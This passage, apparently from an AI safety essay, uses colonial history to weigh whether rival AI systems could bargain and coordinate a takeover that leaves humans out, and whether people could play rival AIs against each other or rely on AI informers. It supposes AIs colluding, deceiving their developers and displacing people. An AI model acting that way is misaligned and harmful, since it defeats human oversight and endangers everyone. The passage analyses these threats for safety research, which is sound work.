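In Ruthenis's illustration, two industrial nations want to colonise a tribe's land. They hate each other much more than either dislikes the tribe, so a clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. The offer is good, but the nations' representatives keep meeting while the tribe waits for an answer. One side hints at the offer to gain an advantage in another dispute. The other works out what the tribe is planning and proposes a better deal, and the two nations divide the land.

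At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. The European powers needed only a meeting and a bargain that each preferred to fighting, and they could reach one without liking each other or seeing themselves as one people.

But colonial powers also fought one another, often with local allies. Britain and France both relied on indigenous allies in their war for North America in the 1750s, and the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) had protected their independence for decades by dealing with both empires. Ethiopia bought rifles from rival European powers and used them to defeat Italy at Adwa in 1896. If AIs are as divided as these empires were, people may also be able to protect themselves by dealing with rival AIs.

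The reply has limits too. When France gave up its North American territory in 1763, indigenous nations in the region lost much of their bargaining power because they could no longer turn to a rival empire. But division among the conquerors didn't always help the conquered. Cortés fought another Spanish expedition in Mexico in 1520, and Spanish factions in Peru fought each other in the 1530s, yet Spain took both regions. AIs might similarly displace people without coordinating very well.

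People may have a stronger position than the tribe in Ruthenis's story. People can negotiate with language models in ordinary language and support their offers with contracts and courts. An AI plotting a takeover has to deceive its developers, which gives other AIs a reason to doubt its promises. One informer could also expose the whole plot. If 20 AIs each have an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that none does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This safeguard is much weaker for near-copies, because they are likely to make the same decision. If all 20 decided together, the chance that none reports it would be 95%.

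These advantages could shrink as AIs become more capable. People might not be able to tell which AI was telling the truth, and they might refuse to offer as much as a rival AI would. But the AIs would still need a way to enforce their bargain after a takeover.

Ruthenis's argument doesn't require an AI to identify with other AIs, so evidence against solidarity doesn't refute it. An alliance depends on r, but an experiment that removes every possible return measures something close to α. GPT-6 Astra's even splits between Blue and Gold, for example, don't show whether it would accept a profitable offer from another AI. To test the argument, researchers would have to let models with conflicting goals bargain with each other and with people, vary how often each pair can talk, and see who gets left out of the deal.
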